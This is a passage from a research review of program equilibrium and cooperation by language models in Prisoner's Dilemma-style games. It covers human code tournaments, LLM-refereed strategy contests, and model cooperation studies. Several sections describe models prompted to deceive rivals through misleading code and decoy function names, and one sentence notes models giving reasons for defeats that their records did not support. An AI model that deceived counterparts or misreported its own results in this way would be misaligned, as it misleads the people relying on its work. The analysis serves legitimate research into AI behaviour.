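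Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, regards this kind of simulation as a more robust route to program equilibrium than proof. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) showed that unless the programs share a source of random numbers, simulation can't produce every equilibrium outcome that Tennenholtz's approach can.

### How much does a program need to know?

Duclaux and colleagues formalized the theory of proof-based programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proofs take up about 159,000 lines, and AI agents wrote most of the code. The researchers proved how each program in a library of eight would play against every other, instead of running the programs, because the searches would take far too long. Two of the pairings, both involving DupocBot, depend on the open question about proof length, so they ran their analysis under both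 possible answers.

They then studied which programs would spread under replicator dynamics, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. When programs could read each other's code, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation under one answer to the open question, and 95.9% did under the other. DupocBot was the only survivor in some populations, but in most it coexisted with an unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot. All three get the same payoff when they play only each other. However, defectors can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, while none of the eight programs can do better against DupocBot than DupocBot itself does.

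In another set of simulations, each program received only a list of possible opponents and their probabilities. It cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a high enough combined probability. The researchers varied this threshold and how much the list revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity).

More information led to more cooperation, with a sharp threshold. When the information reflected how similarly programs behaved and the required probability was 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at an information level of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a required probability of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they had complete information. In a few narrow ranges of low information, populations cycled without settling.

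Cooperation also depends on what the players can see of each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change their program's move without changing what the opponent sees, the equilibria lead to the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

These results assume that the pool already contains suitable programs. Every fully cooperative equilibrium in this library gives DupocBot a probability of at least one ninth. Human tournaments test whether people write such programs and whether the programs work.

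### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen organized an open-source tournament among members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, and published the scores in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013). Entrants wrote programs in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each program played one round against every other program and had ten seconds to read the opponent's code and answer C or D. A program that crashed or ran out of time got a cooperator's payoff, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The rules allowed one entry per person and banned copying code from other entrants, which made the exact-copy equilibrium practically impossible.

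There were 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points from 20 matches, and the next two programs scored 38 and 36. All three ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, with Sy's defecting with 80% probability. If all the programs had cooperated with each other, each would have scored 40.

The scores also show how often the programs cooperated. With these payoffs, two defectors earn 2 points between them, and each cooperative move adds one point to that total. The 21 scores add up to 617 points over 210 matches, so about 47% of all moves were cooperative (slightly more if some programs failed to answer), close to the 50% expected if every program had tossed a coin.

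The order at the top depended a lot on luck. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points despite behaving identically. A reader who ran the tournament another 100 times found that Sy's program came third on average. The new leader, by an entrant named Quinn, had cooperated in the original tournament only with the three programs that always cooperated. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that any opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time. Cooperative programs therefore did not rise to the top even in the more reliable ranking from repeated matches.

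A program by selbram took second place in the reruns. It had defected in every match of the original tournament, just as an unconditional defector would, but selbram had designed it to imitate its opponents, with an extra check meant to make it defect against programs that did not properly simulate it. Selbram had expected many similar programs and a lot of mutual cooperation. A conditional cooperator can have a cooperation rate of zero if it finds no suitable partner.

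Other ambitious programs failed for more ordinary reasons. One entrant, nshepperd, wrote a variation on PrudentBot that crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code. Another had to simplify a program at the last minute because of bugs. The entrant whose program came last had noticed that it cooperated with defectors and defected against itself, but didn't fix it. Random programs were also hard to predict by simulation, since they could cooperate when simulated and then defect in the match.

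The prize also departed from the theory. Only the winner received the half bitcoin on offer, so entrants could benefit from lowering other players' scores. Quinn made opponents time out for this reason, although doing so earned the program no extra points. Proofs about program equilibrium assume that players want as many points as possible, so they don't cover players who want to finish first.

### Simulation in a repeated game

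A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, had 11 programs play matches of 100 rounds. Before each move, a program could run exact simulations of its opponent with any history of play, but it could not read the opponent's code. After each round robin, the organizer removed the lower-scoring half of the field, until one program was left or the survivors tied. The organizer ran the whole tournament 1,000 times.

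In 963 runs, the same three programs reached the final, cooperated with each other in every round and tied. All three used simulations to find out whether the opponent would punish defection, and generally cooperated if it would. They are the clearest case in these tournaments of programs cooperating because they could predict each other.

Simulation also helps when players know which round is last, which normally gives them a reason to defect in that round and then in each round before it. One participant described a program that solves this problem. It cooperates until someone defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. In round 98 of 100, it also simulates the last two rounds and defects if the simulation shows the opponent defecting in either. With Axelrod's payoffs, an opponent that cooperates to the end earns 9 points in the last three rounds. An opponent whose simulated moves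 include a defection earns at most 3, and one that defects in round 98 itself earns at most 7. Two programs with this rule don't simulate each other forever, because neither runs a simulation in round 99 or 100.

In practice, the programs did not close this gap completely. In 32 of the 1,000 runs, a program called TatForTit won by defecting near the end of its matches against a finalist that was still cooperating. Simulation may also have added little in the earlier rounds. One joint winner's author thought plain Tit for Tat would have done about as well.

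### Groups that recognized each other

Entrants were free to coordinate in the Darwin Game, a tournament LessWrong hosted in 2020. In each turn, two programs each named a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program earned the number it had named, and otherwise both earned nothing. Two programs could cooperate by having one name 2 while the other named 3, then swapping each turn, for an average of 2.5 points each per turn. Programs that scored well became more common in the next round.

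Several entrants formed a "clone army" by agreeing to submit programs with shared code. The programs cooperated with each other until round 90, when each could start running its author's own code. This was a looser version of the exact-copy program, and the entrants chose the common text by talking to each other beforehand. The shared code became more aggressive toward outsiders as the game went on.

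The clone army never reached round 90. The organizer reports in *The Darwin Game* (lsusr, 2020) that EarlyBirdMimicBot, entered by Multicore, took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and eventually displaced every other program. It benefited from being recognized as a member of the army, because the clones cooperated with it. But it did not share the clones' hostility to outsiders, and it kept cooperating with outsiders while the two groups wore each other down.

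The result was sensitive to small changes in the game. lsusr published an unofficial run that left out one program by mistake. EarlyBirdMimicBot again did best in that run, but three other programs also survived. The last eight clones died out between rounds 42 and 60. In another run, which had bugs in the game's code, one of the clones won.

EarlyBirdMimicBot could also simulate its opponents, but Multicore worried that running their code might trigger something harmful, and set such strict conditions that the program simulated only a few helper programs. The worry was justified, because a rival, MeasureBot, contained code that attacked programs simulating it. In this game, reading an opponent's program took resources and carried risk, though the theory assumes it does neither.

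### Strategies in plain language

To address the difficulty of analyzing code, Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game, which opened to entrants in 2025, has players submit strategies in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally with the other or takes all of it. A language model reads both players' strategies and applies the dictator's to determine the choice. Every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and against a copy of itself. Glass reviewed the submissions by hand and rejected clear attempts to manipulate the model.

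In the tournament that Glass reported in August 2026, the sum was 60 and each player's payoff was the natural logarithm of 1 plus the amount received. Adding up the two roles gives a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7.55, 6.87, 4.11 and 3.43. The temptation to defect is fairly weak, because sharing costs the dictator 0.68 and gives the recipient 3.43. Claude Opus 4.6 acted as referee for nine strategies:

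| Strategy | Shares with | Strategies it shared with (of 9) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Those that would share with it | 8 | 59.06 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Cooperators that are not "overly generous" | 3 | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | Those that would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 57.65 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | Those with norms of reciprocity | 7 | 56.30 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | Those that seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 55.62 |
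| **Universalizability** | Those whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 55.62 |
| **Intelligence** | Those whose decisions depend on the recipient | 7 | 52.86 |
| **Generous** | Everyone | 9 | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | No one | 0 | 40.43 |

Conditional strategies took the first seven places, as the theory of program equilibrium would suggest. The top two scored almost the same, although one shared with eight strategies and the other with only three. Like PrudentBot, Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional cooperators. Chivalry punishes strategies that do this, so Chivalry and Cooperation coalition take from each other, even though both share with Mirror and with copies of themselves. Glass also simulated selection among the nine strategies. Under strong selection, about 80% of starting mixtures led to a population without unconditional cooperators, and 20% led to one where Chivalry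 protected them.

Only one of the nine strategies always took, and a pool with more takers or more unconditional sharers would have given different scores. Varying the payoffs did not change the main pattern in the selection model, as long as mutual sharing had a higher payoff than mutual taking.

The choice of referee made little difference to individual decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. All the disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counted as reciprocal.

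But some of the cooperation does come from the referees. When Mirror meets its own copy, each shares only if the other would, so the rule allows either both to share or both to take. FairBot's rule looks just as circular, but Löb's theorem settles the outcome. No such theorem applies to a paragraph of English, so the language model has to choose. Claude reasoned that reciprocal strategies such as Tit for Tat cooperate with each other, and decided that Mirror would share. Glass calls this "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". A referee that decided the other way would have made Mirror take from its own copy, with no change to Mirror's text.

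## What do language models write when rivals can read their programs?

People who entered the open-source tournaments rarely managed to write a program that analyzed its opponent and then cooperated. Language models write code much faster than people and can revise it after every match, so researchers can now run such games many times. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did this in a study they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They first tested whether models could predict how a strategy would play by reading its code. They then had a model write programs for repeated games in which each side could read the other's code.

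### Predicting a program's moves

The test, called SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation), uses 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library. The programs are 23 to 278 lines long, and 85 of them make random choices. A model reads each strategy's code and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the correct answers by running the strategies.

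A strategy's name or comments can give the answer away, so they also made two harder versions. For the masked version, they removed all comments and gave the strategies meaningless names. For the obfuscated version, they replaced the names of functions and variables with random strings as well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models that reasoned before answering:

| | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
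|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| **Kimi K2** | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| **Mistral Small** | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| **Qwen 2.5 (7B)** | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Models were much more accurate when they could reason before answering. Mistral Small got only 40% right on the original code when it had to answer immediately. Names in the code mattered much less, and o4-mini lost less than four percentage points when every name was random. The models could evidently follow the logic of the code. However, they may have seen many of these public strategies in training, and might still recognize them after the variables are renamed because the program's structure stays the same.

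SPARC tests only whether a model can tell if a program cooperates with an opponent that never defects. Always cooperate, Tit for Tat, Grim and Forgiver all count as cooperative, because they differ only after a defection. A model could therefore get every answer right without being able to tell a program that retaliates from one that anyone can exploit. PrudentBot's second check is whether its opponent would defect against a program that always defects, and SPARC doesn't test whether models can predict this.

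The scores are also less impressive than they look, since always giving the more common answer would be right more than half the time. Models did significantly worse on random strategies, probably in part because no reader could be sure of the answer for some of them. For example, a program that defects with 10% probability in each round has about a 35% chance of never defecting in ten rounds.

### Writing and rewriting programs

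In the main experiment, both agents in every match ran on Kimi K2, a model whose weights anyone can download. Each agent wrote a plan in ordinary language and then, given a second prompt, turned it into a Python function. The two functions played a match, and each could use the match history and the opponent's current code to choose its moves. After the match, each agent saw its rival's program and the full record of play, and wrote a new program. Each run had ten rewriting rounds, and the researchers did ten runs for each pairing of agents.

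The agents played the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs and matches of ten rounds, and the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. Cooperating means collecting only coins of your own color, each of which raises the combined score by a point, whereas taking one of the other player's lowers it by a point. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner included the Coin Game because Tit for Tat and similar strategies are common in training data, and this game requires a model to work out how to cooperate on a grid.

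All the agents were told to maximize their score, but the rest of their instructions differed. GPT-4o then compared each new program with the rival's previous one and judged whether it tried to exploit a weakness, defended against the rival's approach, copied it, or tried to mislead the rival (a "feint"):

| Type of agent | Instructions beyond maximizing its score | How its programs adapted |
|---|---|---|
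| **Payoff maximizer** | Be efficient, and defend against attempts to lower your score | A mixture of defense and exploitation |
| **Cooperative** | Cooperate whenever possible, do not deceive or harm the opponent, and defend your score if necessary | Mostly defense, with some copying, and little exploitation or deception |
| **Deceptive** | Mislead the opponent where that helps you, including through how your code looks | The most exploitation, and the only frequent feints |

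The last column follows the middle one closely. Kimi K2 adapted its programs to its instructions, but part of the match may come from the labeling method. GPT-4o saw the agents' written plans as well as their code, and the prompt for deceptive agents told them to describe any intended deception in the plan. GPT-4o could therefore detect a feint from the plan alone, even if the code would not have fooled an opponent.

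This seems to have happened in the one deceptive program that the researchers published in full, which Kimi K2 wrote for the Coin Game in the ninth rewriting round. The plan was to consider every possible move, predict the rival's reply, and choose the move with the best result, while hiding this calculation behind a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move` and comments describing "a slightly improved greedy heuristic." The finished program has no decoy and no comments, and the prompt for writing the code had forbidden comments. Only a few bland function names remain of the deception, and a rival that reads the code can see the whole calculation in the main loop.

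The program also chooses moves by the difference between the two players' points, though the agent was instructed to maximize its own points. It predicts the rival's reply using a copy of the rival's rule but, judging by its variable names, confuses the two players' coins. The plan is impressive for a model working without human help, but the execution is less sophisticated.

### Who reads the code, and when

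An agent in this experiment can use its rival's code in two ways. Kimi K2 can study the rival's previous program while writing a new one, or the new program can examine the rival's current code during the match. The arguments for cooperation in open-source games depend on examining the current code. FairBot is safe from exploitation because it analyzes the program it is playing against. A model that has studied only last round's program has to guess whether its rival has changed it.

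Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much programs read their opponents' code during a match. They marked the variable that holds the opponent's code and traced its use through every assignment, function call and condition. In both games this measure was highest in the first round and then dropped sharply. They conclude that agents learned to respond to the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs became simpler as the agents abandoned code analysis for variations on Tit for Tat. Coin Game programs grew more complex until the last round.

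But the agents kept responding to their rivals. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of programs after the first round as developed independently of the rival's previous program and plan. In the first round, Kimi K2 had no earlier program to study, so only its program could read the rival's code, during the match. In later rounds, Kimi K2 could read the rival's previous code in advance and build its conclusions into the new program. The published Coin Game program, for example, contains a copy of the rule that Kimi K2 found in the rival's previous code, instead of reading the current code.

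In other studies, the model relies entirely on reading its opponent's code in advance. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini read a partner's program, write the best response it could, and revise it using test results and scores. The programs quickly reached the best possible outcome in three simple coordination games, but results were unstable in a harder game in which two players had to collect food together. Both players wanted the same outcome in the coordination games, and the researchers made the food game fully cooperative too, so the experiment tests whether a model can coordinate but not whether it would resist a temptation to defect. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the model receives its opponents' source code, a summary of how they behave, or both, and writes a program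 to play against them.

Access to a rival's code does not guarantee that a model will use it well. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, had three models repeatedly rewrite programs for Core War, a game in which programs compete inside a simulated computer. Before each rewrite, a model could open a copy of its rival's code from the previous round. The last column compares each model's win rate with its rate when it had no access to the rival's code:

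| | Rounds in which it opened the rival's code | Rounds won | Change with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

GPT-5 gained the most although it looked at its rivals' code least often, so its improvement probably did not come mainly from reading that code. Across six games, Yang and colleagues also found that models often changed their programs without testing the changes, and sometimes gave reasons for a defeat that the records did not support. Core War has no cooperative outcome, so these results concern only skill. They do suggest that code reading may have dropped in the Prisoner's Dilemma because analyzing an unfamiliar program is hard and Tit for Tat works well without it.

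### Payoffs and selection

Cooperative, payoff-maximizing and deceptive agents all generally scored best against cooperative agents. Payoff maximizers were the strongest in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the pairing. Cooperative agents lost a moderate number of points against the other two types. Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, even though their instructions encouraged deception.

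Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used these average payoffs in the replicator equation to see which types would spread. In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. They suggest that the cooperative type survived because strategies like Tit for Tat are easy to program, while responding to theft in the Coin Game requires a program to reason about space and time. If so, cooperative agents failed in the Coin Game more because a good defense is hard to program than because cooperation itself is weak.

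They describe the stable populations as approximate program equilibria, but stability among three types is a much weaker property than program equilibrium. The cooperative population is stable if two conditions hold:

*a cooperative agent's payoff against its own type > a payoff maximizer's payoff against the cooperative type*

*a cooperative agent's payoff against its own type > a deceptive agent's payoff against the cooperative type*

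In a program equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another permitted program, which here means any Python function that follows the experiment's rules. The three types produced only a tiny sample of these functions.

Some programs outside that sample would do better. Two Tit for Tat programs earn 30 points each in a ten-round match, but a program that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points against Tit for Tat. The prompt stated the length of the match, so Kimi K2 had the information it needed to write this program. Programs could remove this incentive by reading each other's code, but they mostly stopped doing so.

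The agent types in the stable populations are also defined by their prompts. An agent of the cooperative type is Kimi K2 with a particular set of instructions, and it can write a different program every time. The replicator result shows which of the three sets of instructions would spread if people copied the ones that earned the most points, but a fourth set might displace all three. Glass points out that when strategies are readable, anyone can write one that recognizes a particular opponent and treats it differently from all others, so one strategy can dominate another only within a given pool.

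Finally, the calculation treats the average payoffs as exact, although they come from a limited number of runs. If two payoffs in the conditions above are close, a few more runs could reverse the result.

### Ability, instructions and disposition

The study gives good evidence of Kimi K2's ability to turn a general aim into a working strategy, find patterns in a rival's code, and revise its own program in response, even in a game much less familiar than the Prisoner's Dilemma. The study also shows that a few sentences of instructions changed the kinds of programs the model wrote. On their conference slides, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner summarize this result by calling the strategic mechanisms "steerable by objectives."

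The main experiment is much weaker evidence about what Kimi K2 is disposed to do. The cooperative agents had instructions to cooperate, and the deceptive agents had permission to deceive. Since the same model wrote programs for all three types, the differences between them come from the prompts. Comparing models would require several of them to play with the same instructions, and this experiment used only one.

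The payoff maximizers come closest to showing the model's own tendencies, because their instructions didn't mention cooperation or deception. But those instructions mentioned efficiency and defense, and the prompt for all three types asked for "a winning strategy," which may encourage a model to treat the game as a contest. The maximizers' payoffs are also hard to interpret, because a selfish author and a cooperative one might both shift toward Tit for Tat against opponents that retaliate.

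The last round of each match would be more informative, since a program that cooperates there gives up points and gets nothing in return within that match. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report average payoffs instead of cooperation rates by round, so their results don't show how often this happened. Cooperation in the last round could still be self-interested, because defecting could provoke the rival to write a more hostile program for the next match. The last round of the tenth match would give the clearest evidence, since neither agent can respond after it.

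### Cooperating with similar opponents

Cooperation was the explicit goal in one of the study's experiments. The exact-copy program described earlier fails if its opponent's code differs by a single space, so the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for programs that judge more loosely whether the opponent's code resembles their own. In each of ten independent runs, two such programs, written without coordination, played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that immediately followed a round of mutual cooperation.

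Those figures imply that the programs cooperated in only 37 of their other 94 moves, or about 39%. Almost all the defections therefore came at the start of a match or after cooperation had failed. The programs were much more reliable at continuing to cooperate than at starting.

The experiment does not show that checking for similarity helped. The prompt suggested cooperating at first and falling back on Tit for Tat when the analysis was inconclusive, and two ordinary Tit for Tat programs would have cooperated on every move without any such check. Some of the suggested checks were also easy to fool. One counted how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appeared in the opponent's code, but a program that always defects could contain "COOPERATE" a hundred times.

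A more recent experiment, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how similar its opponent was, so models did not have to judge similarity themselves. It sampled each decision ten times. Similarity could matter even to a selfish player. If the score is the probability p that both players will make the same choice, then with Axelrod's payoffs a player can expect 3p points from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning, because a player's choice does not cause the other player to choose the same way.

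In the experiment, similarity scores could induce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and models' choices matched the formal theory more closely when they used more reasoning effort. Cooperation based on similarity became very difficult with more than two players. The link with reasoning effort suggests that at least some of the cooperation came from calculation. A model that cooperates only with sufficiently similar opponents may be pursuing its own score. Researchers would have to test it against dissimilar but cooperative partners to find out whether it is willing to cooperate more broadly.

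## How cooperative are language models when they choose each move?

When a language model writes a program to play the game, how much the program cooperates depends partly on how well the model can code. Many researchers avoid this problem by asking the model to choose every move itself.

### The first studies

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, was published in 2025 but tested older models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models played ten-round games against each other and against simple programs, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. One program defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the first round, and renaming the options or rewording the rules made little difference. GPT-4 resumed cooperating when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

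Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 "particularly unforgiving and selfish", but the defection rates they report are better evidence that it is unforgiving than that it is selfish. Like Grim, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperates and with its own copy, although it knew which round was last and could have gained 2 extra points by defecting in it. GPT-4 exploited a cooperative opponent only when the prompt announced in advance that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, in which case it defected in every round.

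Fontana, Pierri and Aiello described friendlier behavior in *Nicer than Humans* (2025), where Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round games against opponents that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, while Llama 3 mostly defected unless its opponent always cooperated. Cooperating with a random opponent always earns fewer points than defecting, because the model can't influence the opponent's later moves.

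### Seven tournaments with selection

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which language models made 31,949 moves and gave a reason for each. Six of the tournaments began with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies. The strategies included Tit for Tat, Grim, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, a random player, and a program called Bayesian, which estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best response. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round, and none lasted more than 30 rounds.

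The seventh tournament had four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Bayesian and the random player. Every tournament consisted of five round robins, and after each one the more successful types gained copies at the expense of the others. The table shows how often the models cooperated:

| Tournament | Chance of ending | Google model | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
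| | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini** | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| | 10%, with a random player added in each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| **Mostly language models** | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% |

When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated nearly as often as GPT-4o mini. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the Gemini models as "strategically ruthless" and OpenAI's as highly cooperative, but for these two models that description rests mostly on the tournament where the chance of ending was 75%.

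That tournament is also the most informative about the models themselves. Its matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were opening moves. The models had no record of earlier matches, so they could not base an opening move on the opponent's past behavior. Cooperating also meant giving up points. Against Grim, a player that always cooperates would average 4 points per match, while one that always defects would average 5.33. Gemini nearly always defected, while GPT-4o mini nearly always cooperated.

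The models' written reasons suggest that arithmetic may have played a part. In one case, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance of ending but still recommended cooperating because it "could foster trust". Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a 10% sample of all the reasons and found only one case from the 75% tournament where Gemini discussed the match's length and then cooperated. In that case, Gemini had calculated an expected length of four rounds.

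The evidence is limited, despite the total of 31,949 moves, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and some models made few moves. GPT-4o mini made 194 in the 75% tournament before selection eliminated it. Gemini grew from two copies to 16 in the same tournament, and the other eight survivors were all Suspicious Tit for Tat, which also opens with a defection.

### What survival showed

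Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models were highly competitive, since selection almost never eliminated them. In the six tournaments with 12 types of player, however, the models ranked between 4th and 9th in points per move. Survival was also fairly easy because of how the researchers calculated the next population:

*new number of copies = old number × (the type's points per move ÷ the mean for all types)²*

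They rounded the result to a whole number, then made small adjustments to keep the total constant. A type with two copies therefore gains a third only if it scores at least 12% above the mean, and loses one only if it scores more than 13% below, so smaller differences in performance don't show up in the number of copies.

In the 25% tournament with the newer models, every type still had two copies at the end. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that a 25% chance of ending is a "sweet spot" where many strategies can coexist. A simpler explanation is that no type scored far enough from the mean to change its number of copies.

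### How the models responded to defection

The researchers also calculated how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. The model's own move comes first in the column headings, and all the tournaments in this table had a 10% chance of ending:

| Model and opponents | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini**, mostly classic strategies | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
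| **GPT-4o mini**, mostly language models | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash**, mostly classic strategies | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash**, mostly language models | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| **Claude 3 Haiku**, mostly language models | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |

The models behaved almost identically after mutual cooperation and differed most after an opponent had exploited them. GPT-4o mini then cooperated again more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash in every tournament where they met, so this difference seems fairly robust.

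The percentages are less stable. GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often among language models as among classic strategies, with the same instructions and the same chance of the game ending. Pal and colleagues object that such figures average over many different histories. For example, a defection after ten rounds of cooperation looks like a lapse, while the fifth defection in a row does not, but both count as CD. Different opponents produce these histories in different proportions, which is a likely reason for the difference.

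Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini cooperated at almost the same rate in the last tournament (95.8% and 95.7%), even though they responded differently to defection. Claude finished with five copies and GPT-4o mini with three.

### Twenty-five models and 38 games

Affonso's study, published in April 2026, covers many more models, with 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers. The prompts labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F and gave the number of rounds in each game. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested included Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors.

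These rates combine ten games, only four of which are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The others include three games about contributing to a common fund and one about whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. In the bar game, it is debatable which choice is cooperative. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation payoff is 7 instead of 5, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would earn by always cooperating. Their cooperation rate would be only 50%.

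The models also did not all face the same opponents. Affonso had 16 models, mostly small and cheap, play each other, their own copies and fixed strategies such as Tit for Tat. The nine larger, more expensive models played only the fixed strategies, once per opponent in each game. As a result, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from 56 trials and the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash from 616. The number of trials varies widely even among those 16 models, so their mixtures of opponents may have differed too.

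The published figures make it possible to estimate how much this matters. After the first round, a model's cooperation rate is:

*(share of rounds after the opponent cooperated × the model's rate in those rounds) + (share after the opponent defected × the model's rate in those rounds)*

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected. Its opponents cooperated 72% of the time, so it cooperated 68% of the time overall. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68.5% of the time after cooperation and 5.1% after defection, but its opponents cooperated only 50% of the time, so its overall rate was 37%. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, Haiku would have cooperated 51% of the time, assuming it responded to each move at the same rates.

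The opponents' behavior therefore accounts for about 14 of the 31 percentage points between the two models. Part of those 14 points still reflects the models' own behavior, because some opponents cooperate more when a model cooperates with them. Affonso interprets the gap as a sign that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative, but on these figures that effect could be much smaller than the full gap.

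The difference between the most and least cooperative models is much better supported. In the first round, before opponents could influence their choices, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every trial and GPT-5 Nano in 2.4% of trials.

GPT-4o mini took part in both large studies. It cooperated 88% of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournament and 50% of the time in Affonso's games, so neither figure can be treated as its general cooperation rate. The studies differed in their games, opponents, labels and information about the final round, and it is impossible to tell which of these differences caused the gap.

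### Did newer models become more or less cooperative?

Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive Google models. The OpenAI sequence runs from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, so it goes from one size of model to a smaller one as well as from older to newer. Comparing models of the same type gives a more complicated picture:

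| Type of model | Cooperation rate, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI, Mini** | 50.3% (GPT-4o), 38.5% (GPT-4.1), 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| **OpenAI, Nano** | 15.1% (GPT-4.1), 1.5% (GPT-5) |
| **OpenAI, full size** | 53.7% (GPT-4.1), 23.0% (GPT-5.3), 48.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| **Google, Flash** | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0), 28.5% (Gemini 2.5), 56.8% (Gemini 3) |
| **Google, Pro** | 56.2% (Gemini 3), 35.7% (Gemini 3.1) |

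Cooperation did decline across OpenAI's small models and rise across Google's Flash models. The larger models don't follow either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated about as often as GPT-4o Mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less often than Gemini 3 Pro. Someone who replaces a model with a newer one from the same company therefore can't predict whether it will cooperate more, less or equally often.

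Affonso also concludes that a model's developer is the best predictor of how much it cooperates. Grouping the 25 published rates by developer accounts for about 40% of their variation, but seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, partly because three developers have only one model each. The main pattern is that Anthropic's four larger models are close together at the top. OpenAI's models span more than 48 percentage points, as do Google's.

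### The last round

As noted earlier, cooperating in a known last round costs the player points. The table shows cooperation rates across Affonso's ten games:

| Model | First round | Ninth round | Tenth and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
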